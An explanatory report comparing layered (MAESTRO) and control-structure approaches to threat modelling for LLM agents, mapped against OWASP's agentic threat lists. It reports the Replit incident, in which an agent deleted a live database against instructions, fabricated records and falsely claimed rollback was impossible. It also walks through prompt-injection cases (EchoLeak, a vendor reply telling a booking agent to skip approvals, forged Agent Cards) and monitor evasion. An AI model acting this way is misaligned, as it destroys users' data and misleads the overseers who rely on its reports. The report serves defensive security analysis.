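# Layered Architectures and Control Structures for Mapping Hazards of AI Agents

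## Threats, hazards and the system models that connect them

Threat modelling means examining a system's design, while its builders can still change it, to work out how someone could attack it or how it could fail without an attacker. For software agents that run on large language models, analysts often start from a published list of threats and place each one on a simplified diagram of the system. Some diagrams show a stack of architectural layers, as in MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud security. Others show who controls what and what information comes back, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Analysts using one kind of diagram may notice things that those using the other miss, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

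### How a tool-using agent works

A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly requests a call to a software tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. For example, an employee might upload a hotel receipt for 180 euros to an agent that handles expense claims. The program that runs the model sends it the company's instructions, the employee's request, the contents of the receipt and a description of each available tool, all as text. The model replies with a structured request to look up the hotel limit for Lyon. The program runs the lookup and adds the result, 200 euros, to the text. The model reads the longer text and requests a call to the payment tool to send 180 euros to the employee's account. The payment system returns a confirmation number, which the program also adds to the text, and the model tells the employee that the money is on its way.

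The model in this example has no direct access to the payment system. It writes requests that ordinary software carries out, so a check can run between request and execution. But everything the model learns about the world arrives in the same block of text as its instructions. As Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains, nothing reliably marks which parts of that text are commands and which are data, so a sentence hidden in a document, such as the hotel receipt, can carry the same authority as an instruction from the operator. This attack is called prompt injection.

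Most agents have more parts than this. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, describes three typical elements of an agent in *Agentic AI* (2025): planning, memory and tool use. Memory can last for one session or persist across many. A larger system may have several agents that pass messages to each other, sometimes under a coordinating agent.

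### Threat, vulnerability, hazard, loss

In security, a threat is a way an attacker or a fault could make the system misbehave. A vulnerability is the weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as a payment tool that accepts any bank account number. Safety engineers start with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as money paid to the wrong person. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the expense agent, one hazard would be a false claim that is approved and ready for payment. The main difference from a threat is that a hazard does not include how the system got into that state.

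A 2025 incident shows why a list of threats cannot serve as a list of hazards. A coding agent from the AI programming platform Replit deleted a production (live) database. Help Net Security reports that the agent had explicit instructions to change nothing, fabricated thousands of records, and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be rolled back. The loss is the deleted data, and the hazard, in the terms above, is that an agent can run destructive commands on live data when changes are forbidden. The weaknesses OWASP names are too little separation between test and production environments, tools running outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach), and prompts that were executed without validation.

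The threat is much harder to identify. OWASP's catalogue lists the incident under supply chain attacks, although the long description of that entry begins with adversaries who compromise upstream components, and this incident had no adversary. A month later, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, listed the same deletion under "rogue agents". The two accounts also give different triggers, a hallucinated database in the first and a hallucinated maintenance task in the second. The hazard is the same in both, and removing the agent's right to delete live data would have prevented the loss in either case.

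Several threats can also lead to the same hazard. OWASP describes attacks on an expense-claims agent much like the one above. In one, a fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent's memory records them as normal. In another, hidden instructions in a submitted document lead the agent to put speed ahead of verification. In a third, the attacker triggers thousands of low-priority approval requests so that tired reviewers approve the expensive fraud. The catalogue numbers these threats separately and gives each its own mitigations, but all three end with a false claim being approved. An analyst who counts threats will record three findings and may still not have asked what else could lead the system to approve a false claim.

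### OWASP's two lists

OWASP published the first edition of its catalogue on 17 February 2025, with fifteen threats numbered T1 to T15. It sorts them by six questions about the agent, so a team whose agent has no memory, for example, can skip the memory threats.

| Question about the agent | Threats |
|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T8 repudiation and untraceability |
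| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucination |
| Does it act through tools or system commands? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people in order to function? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
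| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | T12 agent communication poisoning; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

Version 1.1 of OWASP's list, from December 2025, added T16 (abuse of the protocols through which agents talk to tools and to each other) and T17 (supply chain compromise). MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for the layered method, uses T16 to T47 for its own additions and notes that these identifiers do not belong to OWASP's list. T1 to T15 refer to the same threats in both lists, but higher numbers may not.

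Each entry in the OWASP catalogue has a number, a name, a description of a few sentences and a set of mitigations. A later section adds short attack scenarios to each entry and, for many, a note on how it relates to OWASP's older list for language-model applications. Under T2, tool misuse, attackers deceive an agent into abusing tools it has permission to use. In one scenario, an attacker tampers with a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. The mitigations include checks before execution, rate limits and logs. Under T10, attackers exploit the limits of human attention, and OWASP recommends automating low-risk decisions and leaving high-risk anomalies to people.

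Judging by their summary descriptions, thirteen of OWASP's original fifteen threats require an attacker or a malicious component. The exceptions are T7 and T8. T8 covers actions that nobody can trace afterwards because the logs are missing or opaque. T7 covers harmful actions that arise "without direct malicious input", from the agent's own reasoning about its goal. In one of OWASP's examples, a home-security agent ranks user convenience above security and approves suspicious access requests to avoid complaints. However, the expanded description of T7 in the same document opens with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

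The format also leaves out the circumstances that make an action dangerous. A call that reserves 500 seats is a serious mistake for a couple on holiday but an ordinary order for a tour operator. The T2 entry covers the possibility that someone could manipulate the booking tool, and its scenario gives one bad outcome, but it doesn't include the conditions under which a given booking is dangerous. Those depend on the particular system, so a general catalogue cannot specify them.

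The second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025), is shorter and meant for setting priorities. OWASP released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. Its categories are agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents (ASI10).

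Sotiropoulos gives each entry a mechanism and an example, and nearly always an impact. The example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and when the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the agent compiles earlier messages and attachments and sends them out of the company. In the ASI03 example, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a less trusted agent during a handover, and an attacker gets that second agent to make a private code repository public. In the example for ASI08, cascading failures, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The false alert can come from an attacker or a hallucination, and in either case the defence agents downstream act on it and shut down parts of the network.

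The "impact" line in these slides comes close to naming a loss, but it applies only to the single example given. A reader of all ten still has to work out which losses matter for their own system and which states lead to them.

### OWASP's case for one team

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* argues that organisations should stop splitting AI safety and AI security between different teams once agents work on live data without supervision. The reasoning, as reported by Cyber Security News, is that a single over-permissive design choice is both a safety flaw and a security gap once an agent can call other software, change code and access live data. In older systems, one team could handle harm a system caused by itself and another could handle exploitation by an adversary.

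Nobody attacked the system in the Replit incident, but the permissions that let the agent delete the database are the same ones an attacker would use through prompt injection. OWASP's point therefore seems right for containment, since removing those permissions deals with both problems. It is weaker for detection and testing, because an attacker, unlike a confused agent, studies the defences and tries again somewhere else. A team that has only rehearsed accidents will be badly prepared for an attacker. OWASP's point supports analysing accidents and attacks together, but the analysis still needs expertise in each.

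### Three meanings of "control"

Permissions of this kind are controls in the security engineer's sense, meaning countermeasures such as authentication, a sandbox or a spending limit.

A control action is a command from a controller to the process it controls. The expense agent's call to the payment tool is a control action whether or not any countermeasure applies to it. STPA takes the term from control engineering, where the standard example is a thermostat switching on a boiler.

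In networking, the "control plane" is the part of a system that configures and governs the rest, as opposed to the part that carries the traffic. Sotiropoulos uses "agentic governance control plane" for a single layer of trust, policy, lifecycle management and audit across many vendors' agents, and treats it as a goal the industry has yet to reach. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* says that identity is becoming the new control plane, which means roughly that administrators will govern agents through their accounts and credentials. An analyst who has a control plane in this sense knows where the administration happens, but still needs a map of which commands the agents issue and what they learn about the results.

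One component can be a control in both of the first two senses. OWASP recommends human confirmation of high-risk actions to mitigate T7, so the confirmation step is a security control. The manager's click on "approve" is also a control action, and a dangerous one if the claim is false. An analyst who records the step only as a countermeasure may never ask when approving does harm.

### What a scaffold has to show

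A scaffold is the model of the system onto which an analyst places the threats from a catalogue. OWASP supplies a simple one, a reference architecture that consists of an application, one or more language models, the tools and services they call, and supporting stores such as long-term memory. It stops short of prescribing a method. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat, but adds that methodologies can deter newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers threats which have nothing specific to do with agents. Practitioners should pick what suits their organisation. So the choice of scaffold falls to the analyst, and four questions help to judge the candidates:

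1. Does the scaffold show where a threat acts?
2. Does it show which command becomes dangerous, and in what circumstances?
3. Does it show which information path has broken?
4. Does it bring out harms that have no attacker?

The Replit deletion illustrates each question. The place was the environment where the agent's tools ran, which did not properly separate test from production. The command was a deletion, which is routine on a test database but ruinous on the live one while a no-changes instruction is in force. The broken information path was the agent's report to the people it worked for, because the agent falsely claimed that rollback was impossible when they needed the truth to decide what to do next. Analysts who began by asking who the adversary was would have had nobody to name.

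Each of the two kinds of model should do well on some of these questions. A layered model is suited to showing where a threat acts, and a control structure is suited to questions about commands and information paths, because it consists of them. A model that does badly on one question can still be worth using, for instance because it takes an afternoon instead of several weeks, or because it reminds the analyst of a component that nobody had drawn.

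## The layered model: MAESTRO from seven layers to ten

A layer in a system architecture is a group of components that do similar work, such as storing data or running programs. Engineers usually draw layers as a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it. On the internet, for example, a browser requests a web page in the same way whether the request will travel over a cable or a radio link, because a lower layer handles the transmission.

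Layering lets a security team examine one group of components at a time. It also helps the team take inventory of the components, since an empty layer may mean that somebody forgot to list something. Layers often match the way companies divide up work, so each can have a named owner, such as a database team for the stored data, a platform team for the servers, and an outside vendor for the language model. Huang (2025), who introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, promises modular development and "clear separation of concerns", and his method begins with an inventory. He doesn't assign owners to the layers, so a company has to do that itself.

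An agent's layers are less separate than a network's. A cable carries a message the same way whatever it contains, but a language model's output depends on the content the data layer supplies, so a prompt injection in a retrieved document can change which tool the model requests. The layers are still a good way to divide the analyst's work, but a fault in one can spread to others. MAESTRO has a separate step for threats that cross layers.

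### The seven layers of 2025

Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety working groups, published MAESTRO on 6 February 2025, eleven days before OWASP released its catalogue. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang built it on a seven-layer reference architecture he had described separately and listed typical threats under each layer, fifty in all.

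| Layer | What it contains | Some of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | Inputs crafted to fool the model; theft of the model through its own interface; hidden triggers |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, vector stores, retrieval pipelines | Poisoned training data; tampering with stored data; data theft |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library; user input that injects code |
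| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud or on-premise machines that run the agents | Infected container images; hijacking of computers for cryptomining |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tools that test agents, track their performance and detect anomalies | Falsified monitoring data; evasion of alerts; sensitive data leaking through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security and compliance measures for all the other layers | Evasion or takeover of AI security agents; bias in those agents |
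| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet applications and users | Impersonation of agents; tool misuse; manipulation of an agent's goals |

A vector store is a database that finds text by similarity of meaning, and a container packages a program with everything it needs to run.

Huang calls layer 6 a vertical layer because it cuts across all the others. Its list of threats is narrower than its title suggests, since all seven entries concern AI agents that do security work, such as an agent that attackers have trained to overlook them. The list has no entry for a permission that is too broad, like the one that let Replit's agent delete live data. The community playbook for MAESTRO fills this gap in its procedural part, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, whose checklist for layer 6 includes role-based access, separation of duties and the handling of passwords and keys.

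Monitoring belongs to layer 5. In five of the layer's six threats, somebody disrupts, deceives or evades the tools that monitor the agents. The sixth is an accidental leak through a log or dashboard. The playbook also assigns to layer 5 the screens on which people approve an agent's actions, although the people belong to layer 7. So when a manager approves an expense claim, both layers are involved.

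The lists overlap and vary in length. Layer 7 has thirteen entries, while five of the other layers have six each. Denial of service, an attack that overloads a component until it stops working, appears in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. That repetition is useful because a company protects a database and a testing system in different ways and probably through different teams. Other overlaps are harder to justify. For example, Huang lists tool misuse under layer 7 but the playbook puts it under layer 3, so two careful analysts could file the same threat in different places.

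Huang also lists eight patterns of how agents work together, with typical threats and mitigations for each. In the hierarchical pattern, for instance, some agents direct others, and an attacker who takes over a senior agent can command all its subordinates. In the pattern for agents that learn from people, an attacker can change an agent's behaviour by manipulating the human feedback. Both threats depend on who directs or corrects whom, which the layered model doesn't show.

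### The case against STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts typically go through a diagram of the system and ask which categories apply to each part.

Huang compares STRIDE with five other methods and finds them all inadequate for agents. PASTA has seven stages and takes the attacker's perspective, but he thinks it is too complicated for modern development. LINDDUN covers only privacy, and OCTAVE covers risk to the whole organisation but lacks enough technical detail. Trike is complex, while VAST, designed for fast-moving software teams, can be too simple for interacting agents. He also thinks none of them covers AI-specific threats properly.

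Some of these threats come from the agent's autonomy, such as a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains. Others come from machine learning. An attacker could add images to a self-driving car's training data so that the car misreads stop signs. Agents may also collude, for example to manipulate prices. Companies also rely on models and libraries from outside suppliers. The models are opaque, which makes it hard to trace an incident to its cause.

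These are good reasons to add categories to STRIDE, but they don't justify using layers on their own. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point if analysts extend it. All six STRIDE categories also appear in MAESTRO: impersonation and repudiation in layer 7, data tampering in layer 2, leaks in layers 2 and 5, denial of service in four layers, and privilege escalation among the cross-layer threats. Huang argues for layers because they allow a more granular analysis and because builders have to secure every part of the architecture.

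*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security testing firm Bishop Fox, objects that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, and that one process may treat it as a trusted insider while another must treat it as a possible attacker. An analyst who has to label each element of a diagram will therefore struggle to label an agent. MAESTRO avoids this problem by splitting the agent up, with the model in layer 1, its stored data in layer 2 and the software that runs it in layer 3. But the agent, as the thing that makes decisions, then has no single place in the diagram. Bishop Fox recommends using both methods and treating agents as potential insider threats.

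Another objection, from Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, is that methods like STRIDE assume deterministic software, which always does the same thing with the same input. Generative models vary from one run to the next, so passing a test offers only statistical assurance. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which deals with threats to the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), describes the similar problem that STRIDE covers attacks on a system's logic but has no natural place for attacks that influence a model's reasoning.

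MAESTRO gives the model its own layer, but the 2025 lists do little about unpredictable behaviour that no attacker has caused. None of the fifty entries is about hallucination. The entry on an agent's goals covers only manipulation by attackers, and the example cause given for the cross-layer threat of spreading misalignment is data poisoning. Even prompt injection appears only in the separate list of patterns, under conversational agents. The playbook's later checklist for layer 1 includes prompt injection, hallucination and non-deterministic output, so analysts could fill this gap in the first lists without changing the layers.

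### The six steps

Suppose a company has built a coding assistant that reads bug reports, searches the company's code, edits files and runs tests. An analyst using MAESTRO would go through six steps.

1. **Decompose the system.** The analyst assigns its parts to the seven layers and writes down what the agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with. The language model goes in layer 1, the bug reports and the searchable copy of the code in layer 2, the program that calls the tools in layer 3, and the container that runs the tests in layer 4. Logs belong to layer 5, access rules to layer 6, and the people who file bug reports to layer 7.
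2. **Identify threats in each layer.** The analyst takes Huang's lists and adapts them. "Compromised RAG pipelines" in layer 2 (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for the model to read) becomes a bug report with hidden instructions.
3. **Identify threats that cross layers.** Here the analyst asks how a weakness in one layer could affect the others. The hidden instructions might lead the model to request a test run that reads passwords stored in the container.
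4. **Assess the risks.** The analyst estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and ranks them. Anyone on the internet may be able to file a bug report, which makes the attack more likely, and the impact depends on what the stolen passwords open.
5. **Plan mitigations.** Some belong to one layer, such as keeping passwords out of the test container. Others cover the whole system, such as monitoring across all layers and a plan for responding to incidents. Huang adds a third group for AI, which includes red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system) and runtime monitoring for unsafe behaviour.
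6. **Implement and monitor.** The team puts the mitigations in place, looks out for new threats and updates the analysis as the system changes.

The second and third steps identify threats, and Huang gives much more help with the second. For the second step, which goes layer by layer, an analyst has fifty entries to adapt. For the third, which looks across layers, there are only five broad types: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of a system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage and spreading goal misalignment. Yet the third step has far more to cover. Seven layers form 21 pairs, and a threat that passes through three different layers in a particular order can take 210 routes. Most of these will be irrelevant to any given system, but the method doesn't show which ones matter. To work that out, an analyst has to know how the system's parts are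 connected, which the layer numbers alone don't show.

The fourth step is also thin. Huang refers to a risk matrix without defining its scales, so two teams could rank the same threats differently. The playbook has scales, with four grades each for severity and likelihood, and ranks mitigations with a formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) / cost

The implementation gap is how far the mitigation still is from being in place. The playbook also gives the highest priority to severe threats that have no mitigation, which can conflict with the formula. If a team numbers the grades from 1 upwards and the gap is the same for both threats, it can be left out of the comparison. A critical but merely possible threat with an expensive fix then scores 4 × 2 / 3, or about 2.7, while a medium threat that is very likely and cheap to fix scores 2 × 4 / 1 = 8. The formula therefore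 puts the medium threat first. That may be a sensible way to spend the first week, but the other rule would put the critical threat first if it had no mitigation.

### From the container to the model

Huang's example of a cross-layer threat begins in layer 4, where an attacker exploits a weakness in the container infrastructure and gets into a running agent. The attacker then inserts malicious data into the agent's data store in layer 2. The next time someone updates the model with that data, the attack reaches layer 1.

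An analyst who examined only layer 2 might record the poisoned store and recommend stricter checks on incoming documents. Those checks might miss this attack because the false data comes from the agent itself, which is authorized to write to its own store. Tracing the attack across layers shows that the company could have stopped it earlier by patching the container platform, or later by inspecting the data before training. If different teams own these layers, each team also learns which threats to the other layers it is guarding against.

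The last link doesn't apply to the many companies that rent their language model from a vendor and never train it on their own data, because the attack can't change the model. The poisoned data can still do harm, since the agent may retrieve it and the model may act on it during an ordinary task. For these companies, the attack runs from layer 4 to layer 2 and then directly into the agent's decisions. An analyst who copied Huang's example unchanged would expect the damage at the next model update, but the damage could begin within minutes.

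Huang's example also stops at the compromised model, before the agent does anything a customer or manager would notice. A poisoned customer-service agent might give wrong opening hours or send refunds to the attacker. The attack takes the same route through the layers in both cases, but the losses are very different.

Smaller threats can also involve two layers. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang et al., 2025) applies MAESTRO to A2A, a protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a file, called an Agent Card, that describes its abilities and gives its address. In one threat, an attacker publishes a forged card on a domain with a misspelled or otherwise deceptive name, and other agents send their tasks to the attacker. The paper assigns this threat to layers 3 and 4, agent frameworks and infrastructure.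 In another, which it assigns to layers 3 and 2, an attacker records a legitimate request and sends it again, so the receiving agent carries out the same task twice. A company can use the layer numbers to see roughly which teams to involve, but it still needs the description to understand how the attack works.

### How OWASP joined its catalogue to the layers

MAESTRO came with its own threats, and OWASP had a separate numbered catalogue. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published on 23 April, applies that catalogue to systems in which several agents work together, using MAESTRO's layers to show the analyst where to look for the threats. The guide also has case studies of real-world systems, including an expense agent.

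The community playbook, which draws on this guide, turns the combination into a procedure. For each of the seven layers, the analyst begins with a table showing which of OWASP's threats T1 to T15 belong there, then goes through a list of further threats. The playbook calls T1 to T15 the "ASI" threats, which is confusing because ASI01 to ASI10 belong to OWASP's separate Top 10. The analyst also considers four risk factors at every layer: non-determinism, autonomy, identity management, and communication between agents. These factors let the analyst find problems that don't fit a single component. Almost any threat, for instance, is more dangerous when an agent is allowed to act without approval.

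The analyst records each applicable threat's source, attack scenario, affected components, and impact, and rates its severity and likelihood. After completing all seven layers, the analyst looks for threats that cross them, then combines the findings from both rounds in one register and removes duplicates. Another part of the playbook, *MAESTRO Layers*, treats "Cross-Layer" as a dimension alongside the seven layers.

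The playbook has seven patterns for the cross-layer round. In one, a hallucination gets into the store from which an agent retrieves information and leads to tool misuse, a path through layers 1, 2 and 3 that requires no attacker. Another combines overwhelmed human reviewers with manipulated trust, in layers 5 and 7. A third is the "confused deputy", a program that somebody with fewer permissions tricks into acting on their behalf. These patterns are more concrete than Huang's five types, and they save the analyst from inventing every route. But the list is fixed, and a system with an unusual design may fail along a route that isn't on it.

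The playbook has ten phases, compared with Huang's six steps. Most of the extra work comes before the search for threats. Analysts first establish what the business uses the system for and how much risk it will accept, then study likely attackers, the boundaries between more and less trusted parts, and the movement of valuable data. The first phase is the closest MAESTRO comes to addressing losses, since a company might state there that it will not tolerate any loss of financial data. A later phase checks the source code to see whether the planned mitigations exist.

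Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* starts from the agent's loop rather than from MAESTRO's layers. He searches for threats in five zones of the loop where attacks enter and spread, and works through scenarios with several stages. He complains that traditional threat modelling treats attacks as isolated events, although attackers run them as long campaigns. He then labels each threat he finds with an OWASP identifier and uses MAESTRO's layers to check that he has covered the whole architecture. That seems a sensible, limited use of the layers, because they are better at showing that an analyst has overlooked a component, such as the logging system, than at suggesting what an attacker would do with it.

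Adoption of MAESTRO has been slower than its supporters would like. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, wrote that companies were already running agents in production without threat models for them. They didn't attribute this to a lack of knowledge, since MAESTRO already provided a conceptual map. *MCPThreatHive* makes a related criticism, that MAESTRO's layers are useful but work at the level of system design and don't detect threats automatically. The same is true of most threat modelling, which people do before a system runs.

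### Version 2: ten layers in three domains

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review. The framework now has ten layers in three operational domains, which match the Alliance's new reference architecture for AI agents. The Alliance says it made the change because agents now act directly on production systems. A compromised agent works like an insider, with legitimate credentials and at machine speed. The Alliance calls the resulting danger "Agency Risk".

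The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which describes the architecture, names the domains and the layers they cover:

| Layers | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge |
| 4–7 | Agency, Environment, and Execution |
| 8–10 | Governance and Accountability |

The Alliance doesn't name the ten layers in its announcements. The middle domain is the largest, and its title suggests that the Alliance now gives more room to agents' actions and surroundings. In the 2025 version, tools and the software that calls them belonged either to layer 3, with the rest of the agent framework, or to layer 7, as part of the ecosystem.

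The bigger change may be in how the framework treats oversight. In 2025 only security and compliance cut across the whole stack, and monitoring was an ordinary layer. The new version has several cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The Alliance calls these layers horizontal and Huang called his vertical, but both terms mean that a layer applies to all the others. The new cross-cutting layers are probably the ones in the third domain, although the announcements don't confirm it.

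Together, the cross-cutting layers enforce what the Alliance calls a centralised "Trust Control Plane", presumably a single point for deciding which agents to trust and what they may do. The announcement doesn't explain who receives the monitoring information or what they can change in response, so it is too early to say whether the plane would give anyone useful feedback. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses a similar name for a governance framework, but it is unclear how the two are related.

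The 2025 guide used OWASP's threat catalogue, T1 to T15, whereas the Alliance aligns the new architecture's ten layers with OWASP's shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It also aligns them with its own catalogue of security controls and an American standards initiative for agents. The Alliance promises separate threat models for different types of agent, and a companion paper on definitions, also titled *AI Agents* (2026), lists eleven types, each with a security profile. Separate models could help with a weakness of the original, in which every analyst started from the same fifty threats whatever the agent was for.

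Ten layers will also make the cross-layer step longer, with 45 pairs of layers instead of 21 and 720 ordered routes through three different layers instead of 210. Finer layers should locate a threat more precisely, but more threats will cross a boundary because there are more boundaries. Whether the extra layers are worthwhile depends on how much the final version helps in finding those routes.

In September 2026 the Alliance still listed MAESTRO v2 as open for peer review, and analysts have kept using the original. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), which analyzes a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses the seven layers with its own rules for assigning threats to them. Anyone comparing such work with later analyses will need to check which version each follows, because the layer numbers have changed meaning. Layer 5 concerns monitoring in the original but belongs to the domain of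 agency, environment and execution in v2.

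## What it means to assign a threat to a layer

Analysts who use the same seven layers can still disagree about which layer a threat belongs to. An analyst who assigns a threat to layer 3 may mean that the attacker gets in there (the entry layer), that the attack changes a component there (the altered layer), or that the harm appears there (the harm layer). If an attacker breaks into a database and corrupts its records, all three are the data layer. Attacks on agents usually span several layers, because text that arrives in one layer changes a decision in another and causes harm in a third.

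### One prompt injection, three layers

Bishop Fox illustrates MAESTRO with an agent that books business flights. The agent reads company policies and employees' travel profiles, queries flight vendors' systems, and can access the company's approval process. In one scenario, a vendor's website returns a crafted reply that tells the agent to ignore the approval steps. The agent could then obey and buy an expensive ticket that nobody has approved.

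The entry layer is 7, the agent ecosystem, because the text comes from an outside vendor, and Bishop Fox lists the scenario there. The altered layer is 1, because the model chooses a different next step, even though no file or setting changes. Leath and Huang also put prompt injection in layer 1 when they analyse a different agent. If harm means the unapproved call to the booking tool, the harm layer is 3, where the community playbook puts tool misuse.

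Schneider sums up MAESTRO's question as "Which layer needs protection?" For the booking agent, all three layers do, and each calls for a different measure. The company could clean the vendor's replies before the model reads them, as Bishop Fox recommends. It could test several models and choose one that resists such instructions better. Or it could have ordinary software block any booking without a recorded approval.

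The refusal also works when the same trick comes by another route. In a second scenario, which Bishop Fox lists under layer 2, text planted in a vendor's or company's file convinces the agent that someone has already given approval. An analyst who files by entry layer records two threats and may hand them to two teams, although filing by harm layer would show one problem with one fix.

Neither the entry layer nor the harm layer always works for classifying a threat. Some failures have no entry layer because nobody attacks. Bishop Fox's agent may also book a flight to the wrong San Jose, or choose the right day in a later year because the ticket is cheaper. These are misreadings of the request, yet the firm lists them under layer 7 as well. The harm layer can also be unclear, because the harm often lies outside the stack. Here the company loses the price of a ticket, and none of the seven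 layers obviously covers that loss.

### Fifteen threats and thirty-six marks

Agentic Threat Modeling, the GitHub project that publishes the community playbook, has a matrix that maps OWASP's threats T1 to T15 to the seven layers, with an eighth column for cross-layer threats. A capital X marks a primary match, and a small x marks a secondary or conditional one. Of the 36 marks, 35 are primary.

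| Marks | Threats |
|---|---|
| 3 | T1 memory poisoning; T3 privilege compromise; T5 cascading hallucination; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T11 unexpected code execution; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |
| 2 | T2 tool misuse; T4 resource overload; T6 intent breaking and goal manipulation; T8 repudiation; T9 identity spoofing; T12 agent communication poisoning; T15 human manipulation |
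| 1 | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop |

Fourteen of the fifteen threats therefore have marks in more than one column, and the average is 2.4. The project clearly doesn't expect each threat to belong to only one column. But a mark doesn't show whether it stands for entry, alteration or harm, and the playbook seems to mix them. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* adds twelve more types of attack that the numbered lists don't cover adequately, and gives the "affected layers" for each. In one, a malicious agent sends a message that another agent stores in its memory. MAESTRO lists layers 2 and 7 as affected, although layer 7 is only where the message comes from. The change happens in layer 2, which holds the memory.

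Some marks also seem to be missing. The playbook explains that in T11 the model writes malicious code in layer 1, the agent runs it in layers 3 and 4, and an effective defence needs measures in all three. It also calls T11 a primary cross-layer threat. If one of T11's three marks is in the cross-layer column, only two remain for the three layers. However, Agentic Threat Modeling's description of the layers names T6, T12, T13 and T15 as the main cross-layer threats, not T11. T10 has a similar gap, since its single mark can't cover both the approval screen in layer 5 and the reviewer in layer 7.

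Agentic Threat Modeling's *License* describes the playbook as a derivative work of OWASP's guide, and the playbook is not an official OWASP product. According to Agentic Threat Modeling's *Changelog* (2026), the project released version 1.0.0 on 13 February 2026 and numbers its versions independently of OWASP's documents. Its terms sometimes differ from OWASP's too. For example, it calls ASI01 "Agent Autonomy Abuse", while OWASP calls it agent goal hijack. The marks are one project's judgement, and anyone who cites them should say so.

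### A rule for the payments protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a software agent shop and pay on a person's behalf. The agent's authorisation is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature shows that nobody has changed the mandate since it was signed, but it doesn't cover the catalogue pages, tool results and messages that the agent read while preparing the mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* lists 48 threats to this arrangement and classifies them by MAESTRO layer, which first required writing a rule for choosing the layer. Under this rule, layer 1 is only for threats that depend on how the model behaves. An attack that changes a tool's description goes in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on what the attack affects.

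Under this rule, planting false text in the material the agent reads before signing belongs to layer 1, while planting malicious text in a tool's description belongs to layer 7. This is roughly the altered-layer reading, and other analysts can apply it because the researchers state it. However, a poisoned tool description also does damage only because the model reads and acts on it, so layer 1 would have been defensible.

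When the researchers sorted the 48 threats by how they work, they put both in the same group because both produce a mandate that serves the attacker instead of the user. Threats in such a group share a goal and a fix, so a company that assigned fixes by layer could give two teams the same job. At the top level, the researchers sorted threats by what an attack corrupts first, such as the agent's context or the authority behind a signature. They decided against sorting by transaction stage, attacker's goal or attacker's capabilities because these describe an attack's surface and not the function that fails. Three of the eight threats they rated high-risk are in layer 3, and each of the three belongs to a different family.

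The team also tagged eleven places where an attack could occur, giving each at least two of the seven layers. The shopping agent has every layer except layer 5, so a layer tag does little to narrow down threats to the agent itself.

One of the attacks the team developed shows a limit of the layer numbers. A user wants a camera for no more than $50. The shopping agent has several sub-agents, and a change to the instructions of one has made it more willing to accept exceptions to the user's limit. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range from $50 to $80. The altered sub-agent doesn't object. The approval screen presents the higher ceiling as headroom for the checkout, the user agrees, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid. The team puts the three linked threats in layers 1, 1 and 3, but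 tags the approval screen, where the user could still have stopped the payment, 4 and 6.

It is unknown whether other analysts would apply the rule in the same way, because the team did not test agreement on layers. For severity, eight independent raters scored 25 of the threats, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell into the same band as the original.

### Excessive permissions in two layers

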